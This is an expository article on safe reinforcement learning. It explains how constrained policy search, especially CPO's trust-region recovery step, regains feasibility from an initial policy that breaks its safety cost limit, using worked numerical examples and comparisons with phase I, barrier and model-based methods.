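# Recovering feasibility in constrained policy search from an initial policy that violates the safety constraint

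## Constrained policy search and the infeasible start

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to increase a numerical reward for the outcomes of its actions. Constrained policy search also assigns a cost to unsafe events, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the average cost within a limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a factory robot arm that learns to assemble a new product. If the arm were free to try anything, it could damage itself or the plant around it, or injure people working nearby.

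Much of the theory assumes that the initial policy satisfies the safety constraint, but often it does not. The algorithm then has to bring the policy within the constraint before the guarantees apply, and in the process it may lose reward and cause some of the accidents the constraint is meant to prevent.

### The constrained problem

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. In current work it is usually a neural network with parameters θ. Running the policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the return J(π) is the expected total reward over trajectories. In tasks with no fixed end, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 keeps the total finite by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t. The cost C(π) is defined the same way, with a safety penalty in place of the reward.

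A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and one or more cost functions with a limit for each. With a single cost and limit d, the problem is:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

A policy is feasible if C(π) ≤ d and infeasible otherwise. The problem itself is infeasible only if no available policy meets the limit, and that case calls for a different remedy. Because the limit applies to an expectation, a feasible policy can still exceed it in an individual run.

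The two-action example is small enough to solve by hand. The agent makes one decision. "Fast" has reward 1 and cost 1, "slow" has reward 0 and cost 0, and the cost limit is 0.2. The policy picks "fast" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), a sigmoid of one parameter, so return and cost both equal p. Training starts at p = 0.8 (θ ≈ 1.39), where the cost is four times the limit. A policy is feasible if p is at most 0.2 (θ ≤ −1.39), and the best feasible policy is p = 0.2, with a return of 0.2. An algorithm that only minimises cost moves p towards 0, where the return is also 0.

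In this example, "fast" adds equal amounts of reward and cost, so reducing cost reduces reward by the same amount. This tradeoff is harsh, since a real robot can often steer round a hazard and lose little reward. However, the feasible set is an interval, which makes the example easier.

### Gradients, surrogates and the trust region

For a small CMDP with known transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy outright. Robots with dozens of continuous state variables are out of its reach, so policy search changes θ a little at a time instead. The direction of steepest increase in return is the policy gradient, and most methods estimate it through the advantage function. The advantage A(s, a) is the extra return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards, compared with following π all along. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence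 and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, write the gradient as

∇J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A(s, a) ∇log π(a|s) ]

where the average runs over the states and actions that the current policy visits. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, the others less so. Cost has its own advantage function and its own gradient, built the same way. In the two-action example at p = 0.8, "fast" has advantage 0.2 and "slow" has −0.8, the derivatives of their log-probabilities happen to be the same two numbers, and the gradient is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. (With a single decision there is no discounting, and the factor in front drops out.)

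A gradient gives a direction but not a distance. To know the cost of a new policy π′ exactly, someone would have to run it. There is an exact formula for the difference between two policies: average the old policy's advantages over the states and actions that the new policy visits, and divide by 1 − γ. But the states that π′ will visit are unknown before it runs. Achiam and colleagues therefore use the states that the current policy πₖ has already visited. This gives a surrogate, an estimate of the new policy's return or cost from data already in hand. The surrogate version of the cost constraint is

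C(πₖ) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[ cost advantage of π′ over states from πₖ ] ≤ d

At π′ = πₖ the average advantage is zero, so the constraint reduces to C(πₖ) ≤ d. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) uses nearly the same expression but moves d to the left-hand side, so its value at the current policy is the violation, C(πₖ) − d.

Surrogates are accurate only near the current policy. The usual measure of nearness is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ; averaged over the visited states, it compares two policies. The trust region is the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current one is at most some small δ. For an update that satisfies the surrogate constraint inside the trust region, Achiam and colleagues prove that

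C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the extra term comes to about 14, on a scale where an agent that pays a cost of 1 at every step totals 100. The experiments went much better than that: in the simpler simulated tasks their algorithm, CPO, held the cost almost exactly at the limit.

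For neural networks even the surrogate problem is too expensive to solve exactly, so CPO simplifies it once more. Write g for the gradient of the return, b for the gradient of the cost, c for the current violation C(πₖ) − d, and H for the matrix that describes how fast the KL divergence grows around the current parameters. The step Δ in the parameters then solves:

maximise gᵀΔ subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

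The two-action example shows why the last condition matters and how it affects an infeasible start. The violation is 0.6 and the slope of the cost is 0.16, so a straight-line extrapolation puts the limit 3.75 units of θ away. The true distance is 2.77, because the sigmoid is steeper in the middle. A step of 3.75 would land at p ≈ 0.09, less than half the limit. A trust region with δ = 0.01 prevents that kind of error, since H is also 0.16 here and θ can move by at most √(0.02/0.16) ≈ 0.35. But such a step lowers p only to about 0.74, so no policy in the trust region is feasible and the constrained update has no solution.

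Achiam and colleagues write that the version of their update with the full guarantee always has a solution "as long as π₀ is feasible", because a feasible policy can be left unchanged. At p = 0.8, leaving the policy unchanged also violates the constraint. CPO has a separate recovery step for infeasible policies, which lowers the cost and ignores the reward.

### Where infeasible starts come from

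The most common source of an infeasible start is random initialisation. In *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) note that training with methods like CPO usually begins from a random policy, which needs many updates before it can satisfy the constraint. Their own method handles a stricter constraint that must hold at every step. The algorithm for long-run average costs in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) takes a random policy as input and includes a recovery update for policies that turn out to be infeasible.

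Random policies are not always unsafe, though. One task of Achiam and colleagues rewards a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but limits the time it may spend outside a smaller safe area. Under a comparison method that adjusts the penalty for unsafe behaviour during training, the robot stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. A robot that can barely move is unlikely to leave the safe area. Random initialisation is probably most harmful when staying safe requires skill, as in keeping a car in its lane.

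Pretraining on reward alone is more likely to produce an infeasible policy. To check that their limits had any effect, Achiam and colleagues also trained policies with TRPO, a trust-region method that ignores cost, and the best unconstrained behaviour broke the limit in these environments. If a cost limit is added to a finished policy of this kind, the policy will probably start outside it, perhaps by a wide margin. A crude recovery may also destroy skills the policy has already learned, such as running, whereas a random network has no skills worth preserving.

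The limit d can also tighten after training. This especially affects well-trained policies, because where reward and cost conflict, the best feasible policy tends to be right at the limit, so even a slight tightening makes it infeasible. In the two-action example, the starting point p = 0.8 is the best policy for a limit of 0.8. If the limit is then cut to 0.2, the same policy exceeds it by 0.6.

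A policy can also become infeasible because the environment changes. Its cost depends on the transition probabilities and starting states as well as on the network, so the same parameters can have one cost in the simulator and another on the physical robot. If a slippery floor doubled the expected cost of "fast", the policy p = 0.2 would go from exactly at the limit to twice the limit.

Finally, a policy can leave the feasible set during training, when approximation or sampling error makes a bad update look acceptable. Achiam and colleagues added their recovery step for this case. A single step within a trust region usually exceeds the limit only slightly, but a policy pretrained on reward may start far outside it, and a recovery step designed for small violations then has to run many times in a row.

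### Phase I and phase II

In nonlinear programming, the general theory of optimising a function under constraints, the standard method for handling an infeasible starting point has two phases. Phase I ignores the objective and looks for a feasible point. Phase II optimises the objective from that point. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, introduces the two phases for barrier methods, which have to start strictly inside the constraints.

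For constraints fᵢ(x) ≤ 0, their basic phase I method adds a variable s and minimises it subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ s for every i. A starting point is always easy to find, because any x in the domain works if s is set to 1 plus the largest fᵢ(x). As soon as s drops below zero, x strictly satisfies every constraint and phase II can begin. If the minimum of s is above zero, no feasible point exists, and the method produces a proof of this. If the minimum is exactly zero, a feasible point may or may not exist.

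With one cost, fᵢ is C(π) − d, and phase I minimises cost until it falls below the limit. How much work remains for phase II depends heavily on when phase I stops. In the two-action example, if phase I stops as soon as it can, p ends just under 0.2 and phase II has almost nothing left to do. If phase I continues to the minimum, p approaches 0 and phase II has to raise it back towards 0.2.

With several constraints, the result also depends on how violation is measured. Boyd and colleagues compare two measures on a set of 100 linear inequalities in 50 variables, where no point satisfies them all. Minimising the largest violation gave a point that met 39 of the inequalities, while minimising the sum of the violations gave one that met 79. Neither answer is wrong, but a designer with several safety limits would want to know which method a recovery procedure resembles.

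The proof of infeasibility depends on convexity. In a convex problem, the straight line between any two feasible points stays feasible, and any local minimum is a global minimum. *A proximal augmented Lagrangian method for nonconvex optimization* (2025) sets up a phase I for nonconvex problems, where the solver is guaranteed to reach only an approximate KKT point, roughly a point from which no small move improves the objective to first order without violating the constraints further. Such a point may still be infeasible, so the result needs to be checked. Phase I found no feasible point on one standard test problem, and with one choice of solver it also failed on a second.

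### What policy search changes

Policy search is a non-convex problem, as Ding and colleagues prove with an example of two successive decisions. In the first state, the agent can either collect one unit of utility or move on to a second state, where one action collects the unit and the other collects nothing. The constraint requires an expected utility of at least 0.9. Counting the missing utility as cost turns this into a limit of 0.1 on the probability of ending with nothing. One policy moves on with probability 10/11 and then picks the good action with probability 10/11. Another moves on with probability 1/11 and then picks the good action with probability 1/11. Both end with nothing about 8% of the time, so both are feasible. Averaging their parameters gives a policy that takes each action with probability 1/2. It ends with nothing 25% of the time, so it is infeasible.

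Two safe policies can have an unsafe policy halfway between them in parameter space, and a cost-minimising search can get stuck above the limit even when some policy meets it. This difficulty comes from the parameters. The CMDP itself is a linear program when described by how often the agent takes each action in each state, and Ding and colleagues use that structure. For policies that store a separate parameter for every state and action, they prove convergence to the best feasible policy, provided that some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit. They say that the result extends to any starting point, which would include infeasible ones. However, the guarantee covers the violation averaged over all iterations, so many of the policies run along the way may exceed the limit. For neural networks, the result holds only up to an error that depends on how well the network can represent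 the functions it needs to.

The second difference from the textbook is that C(π) has to be estimated. Boyd and colleagues assume the solver can compute fᵢ(x), whereas in policy search the algorithm runs the policy a number of times and averages the results. Suppose p has fallen to 0.25 in the two-action example, still a quarter over the limit of 0.2, and the algorithm checks feasibility on 100 runs. The sample average will be 0.2 or lower about 15% of the time, and the policy will pass. Rare accidents are even harder to detect. If an accident occurs once in 1,000 runs, a batch of 100 will miss it about 90% of the time. To reach an error of ε, the method of Ding and colleagues needs on the order of 1/ε² updates when values are exact, and 1/ε⁴ trajectories when they are estimated from samples. Halving the error then takes sixteen times as many trajectories.

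The agent also has to carry out each of those trajectories, whereas a numerical solver can pass through thousands of infeasible points and use only computing time. In the two-action example, a batch of 100 runs at p = 0.8 incurs about 80 units of cost where the limit would allow 20, and after one trust-region step the next batch still incurs about 74. Larger batches would make the estimates steadier, but they also add to the harm while the policy is infeasible. This harm hardly matters in a simulator, but on a physical robot it may matter more than the final return. Two procedures that reach the same feasible policy can differ widely in the damage they do along the way. Belouadah and colleagues therefore measure recovery by how long a method takes to restore feasibility, how much reward it keeps in the meantime, and how often it breaks the limit over all of training.

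## Finding out what is infeasible: the policy, the limit or the method

The estimated cost can exceed the limit at the start of training for several reasons. The excess may be noise in the estimate, the limit may be out of reach for every policy, or the policy may be fixable but the chosen algorithm cannot start from it. A recovery phase fixes only the last of these. Checking which one applies requires some runs of the policy and, ideally, a simulator, but it usually takes less effort than finding out after a few hundred failed updates.

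### Is the violation real?

With n runs, the sampling error of the cost estimate shrinks as 1/√n. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, gives a cautious figure for that error. If the cost of a run always lies between 0 and B, then with 95% probability the average is within

B · √( ln 40 / (2n) )

of the true expected cost. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, apply the same inequality to discounted totals. For a cost of at most 1 per step, B is then 1/(1 − γ).

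A violation is clear when the whole error interval lies above the limit. If the true cost exceeds the limit by g, this happens reliably once the error is no more than g/2, which takes about 7.4 · (B/g)² runs. In the two-action example, where B = 1 and the limit is 0.2, the numbers are:

| True cost | Excess over the limit | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 21 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 82 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 2,952 |
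| 0.21 | 0.01 | 73,778 |

An ordinary first batch is therefore enough to confirm the violation at p = 0.8. Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance of the cost. A normal approximation reduces the 2,952 runs to about 1,150, but the number still grows with the square of B/g. The distinction probably isn't worth that many runs for a policy as close to the limit as p = 0.25, since a single ordinary constrained update can reach the limit from there with the trust region used earlier.

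More runs do not reduce the error that comes from stopping each run early. Ni and Kamgarpour bound this error by γ^H/(1 − γ) for runs of H steps. With γ = 0.99, a run of 200 steps can miss up to 13.4 units of discounted cost out of a possible 100, and bringing the bound below 1 takes about 460 steps. If costs are never negative, the error always makes the policy look safer than it is.

### Does any policy meet the limit?

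The natural test is to run phase I until the cost stops falling. If the lowest achievable cost is C_min, the margin is

ζ = d − C_min

This is the Slater constant, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses it in this form to measure the size of the feasible region. If ζ is positive, the problem is strictly feasible, meaning that some policy meets the limit with room to spare. If ζ = 0, the limit is only just attainable, and if ζ is negative, the problem is infeasible. In the two-action example, the cost can be made arbitrarily close to 0, so ζ = 0.2 and the violation at p = 0.8 is due entirely to the policy.

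The CSPO algorithm of Belouadah and colleagues can start from an infeasible policy, but its analysis still assumes strict feasibility, meaning that some policy satisfies the constraint with a positive margin. One reason for such assumptions is that they bound the multiplier, the weight that many algorithms put on cost. If a policy with return J₀ has margin ζ and the best feasible return is J*, the correct multiplier is at most (J* − J₀)/ζ. In the two-action example, "slow" has return 0 and margin 0.2, and the best feasible return is 0.2, so the bound is 0.2/0.2 = 1, which is also the exact multiplier. The bound grows as ζ shrinks, and the algorithm may need a very large multiplier to keep the cost down.

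Tian, Yang and Szepesvári (2024), in *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in q_π-realizable Constrained MDPs*, give an algorithm that takes the margin ζ as an input. They remark that ζ can be estimated beforehand by running an ordinary, unconstrained planner on the constraint function alone, which adds to the number of samples rather than multiplying it. The estimate is useful because their bound on the number of simulator queries rises steeply as ζ shrinks. It grows as 1/ζ³ if the final policy may exceed the limit by a small error, and as 1/ζ⁶ if it may not exceed the limit at all. These are upper bounds, and a real problem may be much easier. But some dependence on ζ is unavoidable. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Tian and colleagues cite a lower bound that grows as 1/ζ² when no violation is allowed.

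With several limits, one policy has to meet all of them at once. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines the margin ζ as the largest value, over all policies, of a policy's smallest slack on any constraint. Testing each limit separately can miss a conflict between them. Suppose the two-action example also required the agent to pick "slow" at most 70% of the time. Each limit is easy to meet alone, but one needs p ≤ 0.2 and the other p ≥ 0.3. The best compromise, p = 0.25, breaks both by 0.05, so ζ = −0.05. Finding ζ is the phase I problem of Boyd and colleagues with the sign reversed.

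### When the cost search fails

If the search finds a policy below the limit, and enough fresh runs confirm it, the problem is feasible. If the search finds no such policy, the problem may still be feasible. The planner that Tian and colleagues use is guaranteed to be near-optimal if a known set of features can represent the value of every policy linearly. Gradient descent on a neural network has no such guarantee and can stop at a local minimum.

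A robot that has to cross a ravine shows how. It can take a rough path, where it falls 30% of the time, or a narrow bridge. It chooses the bridge with probability q and crosses it safely with probability r, so the probability of a fall is

C = 0.3(1 − q) + q(1 − r)

The limit is 0.2, and training adjusts q and r directly, keeping both between 0 and 1. It starts from q = r = 0.1, where C = 0.36. The robot falls in nine out of ten bridge crossings, so gradient descent mostly lowers q. By the time q reaches 0, r has only risen to about 0.11. The robot no longer uses the bridge, so its crossing skill has no effect on C and r stops rising. Any small increase in q would raise C, so the search ends at C = 0.3. But a robot that always takes the bridge and has learned to cross it never falls. The same search finds that policy when it starts from q = r = 0.5.

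After a failed search, it is worth trying several different starting policies, and perhaps a larger network or more exploration, before concluding that the limit is impossible to meet. Even then, the conclusion is only a judgement. Proving it requires a lower bound on the safety cost of every policy, and that bound must exceed the limit. Linear programming can provide the bound where it is practical, and sometimes physics can too, for example when a certain share of runs begin in a position where an accident is unavoidable.

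Without a simulator, minimising cost becomes a recovery phase rather than a diagnosis made before recovery. The policy it finds is the natural place to resume training.

### If the limit really is too tight

When a feasible policy exists but has no margin, loosening the limit slightly creates one. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) notes that loosening the thresholds by some amount gives a margin of the same size. When ζ is negative, the limit has to move by more than |ζ|. Whatever optimiser is used, someone has to decide whether the looser limit is acceptable.

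Another option for problems without a margin is an algorithm that doesn't need one. In *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025) analyse a setting where the constraints in each episode come from a fixed but unknown distribution. Without assuming strict feasibility, they bound both the total violation and the total shortfall in reward over T episodes by roughly √T, so with a hundred times as many episodes, the bound on the average per episode is about a tenth as large. This covers ζ = 0 but cannot cover a negative ζ, because if every policy exceeds the limit by at least 0.05, the total violation is at least 0.05T, which eventually outgrows any multiple of √T.

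### Limits on average and limits in every state

So far the limit has applied to an expected cost. Some applications instead require that the agent never enter an unsafe state, and feasibility then depends on where each run begins. Yang and colleagues call a state feasible if some policy can start there and satisfy the constraint at every later step. The maximum feasible region contains all such states. Within it, each policy has its own feasible region, which contains the starting states from which that policy stays safe.

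A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres to stop. If it starts 40 metres from a wall and has no room to steer around it, it will crash under every policy. Suppose one run in a hundred starts this way and a crash has a cost of 1. No policy can then have an expected cost below 0.01. A limit of 0.2 on the expected cost still leaves a margin of up to 0.19, but a rule against ever crashing is infeasible. A designer needs to know which starts make a crash unavoidable before blaming the policy for breaking such a rule.

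Training on the worst starting conditions fails when they include one that no policy can survive. Every policy then has the same worst case, so the objective gives no basis for choosing between them. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) gives the example of an extreme snowstorm combined with a high initial speed. A policy that trains only on this case learns nothing about driving in milder weather.

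Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE) learns which starting conditions are feasible while it trains the policy. With deterministic dynamics, one safe run proves that a condition is feasible, but a crash doesn't prove that it is infeasible, because a better policy might have avoided the crash. FGE therefore stores every condition that some earlier policy has handled safely, and it trains a classifier on a mixture of these stored successes and the results of current runs. An infeasible condition never produces a safe run, so a perfectly trained classifier gives it a score of zero. The stored successes raise the scores of feasible conditions that the current policy handles badly. For example, if a condition is equally common in both sources and the current policy always crashes there, the condition scores 0.5 when half of the training data are stored successes and 0.9 when nine tenths are.

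FGE then uses the classifier to choose which conditions to train on. Some runs start from the original distribution of conditions, and some from conditions that the classifier currently marks as infeasible, in case the policy can learn to handle them. The rest come from a rehearsal buffer of conditions believed feasible on which the policy has done poorly. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot must handle a small gap between two platforms. The robot soon learned to stay safe on flat ground. FGE then took about a third of its samples at the gap and eventually solved it. A competing method that also adjusts its starting states failed at the gap.

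So and colleagues report that, across tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, FGE achieves over 50% more coverage of challenging initial conditions than the best existing method. The true feasible set is unknown, so they count a condition as feasible if any of the compared methods made it safe. They judge difficulty by how well a policy performs after training on randomly varied conditions. The count leaves out any condition that no method made safe, even if some policy could handle it, so the result doesn't show how much of the true feasible set FGE has found.

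FGE has no task reward, so it can map the feasible starts but cannot by itself trade safety against performance. It also relies on deterministic dynamics, because a single safe run may be luck if chance affects the outcome. The stochastic case is one that So and colleagues leave to future work.

### Can the method start from here?

The remaining possibility is that a feasible policy exists but the algorithm has no valid first step. Log-barrier methods are the clearest case. They replace the constraint with a term that falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit from below:

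maximise J(π) + η · log(d − C(π))

where η > 0 sets the strength of the barrier. In the two-action example the objective is p + η log(0.2 − p). Its maximum is at p = 0.2 − η, so with η = 0.01 the policy settles at p = 0.19 and gives up 0.01 of return. At p = 0.8 the objective needs the logarithm of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which does not exist.

A program may not report the error, because the update needs only the gradient and many implementations never evaluate the logarithm. The barrier contributes −η/(0.2 − p) to the slope in p. At p = 0.8 this equals +η/0.6, which is finite but has the wrong sign, so the barrier pushes p up, towards higher cost. Checking the sign of d − C(π) before each update would catch the error.

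*IPO* (2019), short for interior-point policy optimisation, brought the barrier to deep reinforcement learning. It adds a logarithmic term for each constraint to an ordinary policy-gradient objective, so it handles several constraints without further changes. The method is simple and its loss of reward shrinks with η, but it needs a feasible initial policy. Even from a feasible start, a step that is too long can jump across the barrier. In a small grid world, Ni and Kamgarpour had to tune IPO's step size by hand before it kept its policies safe.

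Ni and Kamgarpour analyze LB-SGD, an algorithm that chooses its step size from confidence bounds on the costs and gradients. It requires a known starting policy that satisfies every constraint with some margin. They point out that without one, safety throughout learning is impossible, because the initial policy already counts as part of learning. With such a policy, and under some conditions on the policy class and the shape of the constraints, every policy the algorithm runs is feasible with high probability, and the last one is close to optimal. LB-SGD needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples to reach an error of ε. The best comparable method they cite needs on the order of 1/ε⁴, but it only keeps the average violation at zero, so individual policies may exceed the limit.

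A barrier method can start from a policy just inside the limit, but it then needs many more trajectories. Near the boundary, a small error in the estimated cost causes a large error in the barrier's gradient, and the number of trajectories in Ni and Kamgarpour's bound grows as the inverse fourth power of the distance to the limit. In the two-action example, a barrier method that takes over at p = 0.19 would need 10,000 times as many trajectories for its first gradient as one that takes over at p = 0.1. A recovery phase that precedes a barrier method should therefore continue until the policy is well inside the limit. Penalties that remain defined outside the feasible set do not require this margin.

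A newer group of methods needs prior knowledge of the environment good enough to certify a safe policy. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from a rough model of the dynamics and a bound on its error. It assumes that at least one policy keeps the cost below d − Δ, for some positive Δ, under every set of dynamics within that bound. Its algorithm, SBSRL, samples many possible versions of the dynamics and accepts only policies that meet a slightly tightened limit in all of them. SBSRL also requires each policy to visit enough uncertain situations to improve the model, and it stops when no safe policy can do so.

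This assumption can hold even while the agent is running an infeasible policy. Suppose the designer of the two-action example knows only that "fast" has a cost between 0.8 and 1.2. A policy with p = 0.1 then has a cost of at most 0.12, so a certified safe policy exists even if the agent is now running at p = 0.8. SBSRL could discard the current policy and plan a new one using its models. Vignola and colleagues consider safe exploration ill-posed without such knowledge, because there is no basis for certifying any policy.

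Under the assumption, the theory guarantees a high probability that every episode meets the expected-cost limit, and a near-optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. In two simulated swing-up tasks, SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it. SBSRL was also tested on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around an obstacle. After preparation on recorded real-world trajectories, the car improved on the reward of its initial policy and remained safe while learning. The car experiment used neural networks instead of the models covered by the theory, so its results support the method but fall outside the guarantee.

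SBSRL's final policy is guaranteed to be near-optimal only among policies that a continuous path of safe policies connects to the certified set. If the best policy lies in a part of the feasible set disconnected from the certified set, SBSRL may never reach it, because every path to it would pass through unsafe policies.

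## Recovery steps that reduce cost alone within a trust region

CPO's recovery step lowers the cost as far as one trust region allows, and CPO repeats it until the ordinary update has a solution again. The step adds little computation because it uses only quantities that CPO already estimates. Unlike a barrier method, it can start from an infeasible policy, and it doesn't need a model of the environment, whereas SBSRL needs a rough one.

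### When the ordinary update has no solution

At each iteration, CPO runs the current policy and estimates the gradients g and b of return and cost, the violation c, and the KL matrix H. It then looks for the parameter change Δ that maximizes gᵀΔ subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ. The approximations of return and cost are linear, but that of the KL divergence is quadratic because its value and slope are both zero at the current policy.

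The trust region is then an ellipsoid centred on the current parameters, and the linearised cost limit is a plane with the permitted changes on one side. If the policy is feasible, the centre is on the permitted side, so there is always a solution. If the policy is infeasible, the centre is on the other side, and a solution exists only if the ellipsoid reaches the plane.

To find out whether it does, minimise bᵀΔ over the ellipsoid. At the minimum, a plane of constant cost just touches the surface, so b is parallel to HΔ and Δ is a negative multiple of H⁻¹b. Extending that direction to the surface gives the largest cost reduction that the linear model allows in one step:

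√(2δs), where s = bᵀH⁻¹b

The update has no solution if c > √(2δs), which is the same as c²/s > 2δ.

The threshold in the test depends on whether the trust region is written with a factor of ½. The appendix of Achiam and colleagues omits the factor and writes the trust region as ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ, so its test is c²/s > δ. Code that combines this test with the main text's trust region, which includes the ½, starts recovery too early, at about 71% of the violation that one step could remove. Some updates then reduce only the cost when they could also have improved the reward.

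If there is a solution and both constraints bind, it has the form

Δ = (1/λ) H⁻¹(g − νb)

with ν = (λc + r)/s and λ = √( (q − r²/s) / (2δ − c²/s) ), where q = gᵀH⁻¹g and r = gᵀH⁻¹b. The number ν is the multiplier. CPO computes it afresh at each update, so it does not have to wait for the multiplier to build up over many iterations. The formula for λ also contains the feasibility test. As c²/s approaches 2δ, the denominator goes to zero, and beyond that point the square root has no real value.

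### The recovery step

When the test fails, CPO replaces the update with

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − √( 2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b) ) · H⁻¹b

This is the change that gave the largest cost reduction above. The vector b points in the direction where cost rises fastest per unit of parameter change, and the minus sign reverses it. Multiplying by H⁻¹ corrects for some parameters affecting the action probabilities much more than others. The square root sets the step's length so that it ends on the boundary of the trust region.

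Multiplying the cost gradient by H⁻¹ matters most when the policy is nearly deterministic, as policies pretrained on reward often are. In the two-action example at p = 0.99, the cost gradient b is only 0.0099, so plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 would barely move θ. But H is also 0.0099, so H⁻¹b = 1. With δ = 0.01, the recovery step moves θ by 1.42 and lowers p to 0.96.

The length of the step does not depend on the size of the violation. Doubling b also leaves the whole expression unchanged, so only the direction of b has to be right. The feasibility test does depend on the size of b. If b is estimated at twice its true size, the apparent reach of one step also doubles, and CPO may then attempt an ordinary update that moves only half as far as it should. Achiam and colleagues ran into a related problem in their harder tasks. They greatly overestimated the cost gradient, and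 the algorithm took unsafe steps, until they discounted later terms more heavily in estimating the cost advantages.

Constrained Policy Optimization calls the recovery step principled because the ordinary update approaches it as the overlap between the trust region and the steps that satisfy the linearized cost constraint shrinks to a single point. Suppose a policy has two parameters. The first affects only the cost and the second affects only the return, both with slope 1. If the KL Hessian H is the identity matrix and the trust-region limit δ is 0.01, a step can be at most 0.1414 long. When the policy exceeds the cost limit by 0.10, the ordinary update changes the parameters by (−0.10, +0.10). When the violation is 0.14, nearly all of the step must go toward reducing cost, and the change is (−0.14, +0.02). At 0.1414 the change is (−0.1414, 0), which is the recovery step.

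So CPO's behaviour does not change abruptly at the point where recovery begins. This is a good reason to ignore the reward when the violation is small, but no reason to ignore it when the violation is ten times what one step can remove. With a violation of 0.5 in the same example, the step (−0.122, +0.071) would achieve 87% of the possible cost reduction and half the possible increase in return.

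After either kind of update, Achiam and colleagues run a backtracking line search. It checks the proposed parameters on the trajectories already collected, using the actual KL divergence and the surrogate cost instead of their quadratic and linear approximations. If a check fails, the search shortens the step and tries again. During recovery, the search cannot require the policy to meet the cost limit, because no policy in the trust region is expected to do so. Shortening the step would only leave the policy further above the limit. An implementation has to use a weaker check, such as requiring the estimated cost to fall.

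The direction of the step depends on the estimate of b, which is poor when accidents are rare. If a batch contains no accident, it provides almost no information about how to avoid one. Achiam and colleagues add to the cost a learned prediction of the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (5 in their simplest task, 20 in most of the others). Near misses then also contribute to b, and the constraint becomes stricter than the original, which gives some room for error. In their comparison, the extra term almost completely made up for the approximation errors in CPO.

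The formula also covers only one cost, and all of these experiments had a single constraint. With several constraints, there is no single b to follow, so the designer has to choose, as in phase I, between reducing the largest violation and reducing the sum of all violations.

### Ten steps in the two-action example

At p = 0.8, b, g and H are all 0.16, so s = 0.16²/0.16 = 0.16. With δ = 0.01, the largest cost reduction in one step under the linear approximation is √(0.02 × 0.16) ≈ 0.057. The violation is 0.6, more than ten times as much, so CPO takes a recovery step, which lowers p to about 0.74. The cost falls by 0.063, slightly more than predicted, because the sigmoid gets steeper towards the middle.

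The quadratic approximation of the KL divergence is slightly off as well. The true divergence of this step is 0.0114, so a strict line search would shorten the step by about 6%. Leaving that aside, recovery proceeds as follows:

| Recovery steps taken | p | Violation | Largest linear reduction in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 0.671 | 0.471 | 0.066 |
| 4 | 0.530 | 0.330 | 0.071 |
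| 6 | 0.390 | 0.190 | 0.069 |
| 8 | 0.262 | 0.0616 | 0.0622 |

After eight steps, the limit is just within reach, and CPO returns to its ordinary update. The ninth update should bring p to 0.2 but only brings it to 0.205, because the sigmoid is now flattening out and the linear approximation overstates the reduction. The tenth brings it to 0.20004. Later updates would keep approaching the limit without crossing it, for the same reason. That is close enough for most purposes, but a method that must start strictly inside the limit could not start from these policies.

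If the algorithm runs 100 trajectories before each update, the agent incurs about 298 units of cost above the limit before the ninth update. A smaller trust region increases this excess because the number of steps grows as 1/√δ. With δ = 0.0001, recovery takes about 91 steps and, with the same batch size, incurs roughly 2,800 units of excess cost. Practitioners usually choose a small δ out of caution, which works when the policy is feasible, but during recovery a small δ keeps an unsafe policy running for longer.

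In a larger problem, where many different policies have the same cost, nothing in the recovery step favours those with a higher return.

### What the guarantee covers

CPO's violation bound limits the next policy's cost to d plus an error term for any update that solves the surrogate problem, even if the current policy is infeasible. At p = 0.262, for example, the current policy is above the limit but the linearised update has a solution. The bound would cover the next policy if it solved the full surrogate problem.

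If the current policy violates the constraint, CPO's bound on how far the return can drop in one update no longer holds. The proof of that bound requires that leaving the policy unchanged would satisfy the constraint, and here it would not. Meeting the limit may then require giving up more return than the bound allows.

At p = 0.8 neither bound applies, because no policy in the trust region meets the limit. The general inequality behind both of them still says something about a recovery step:

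C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ C(πₖ) + predicted change + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

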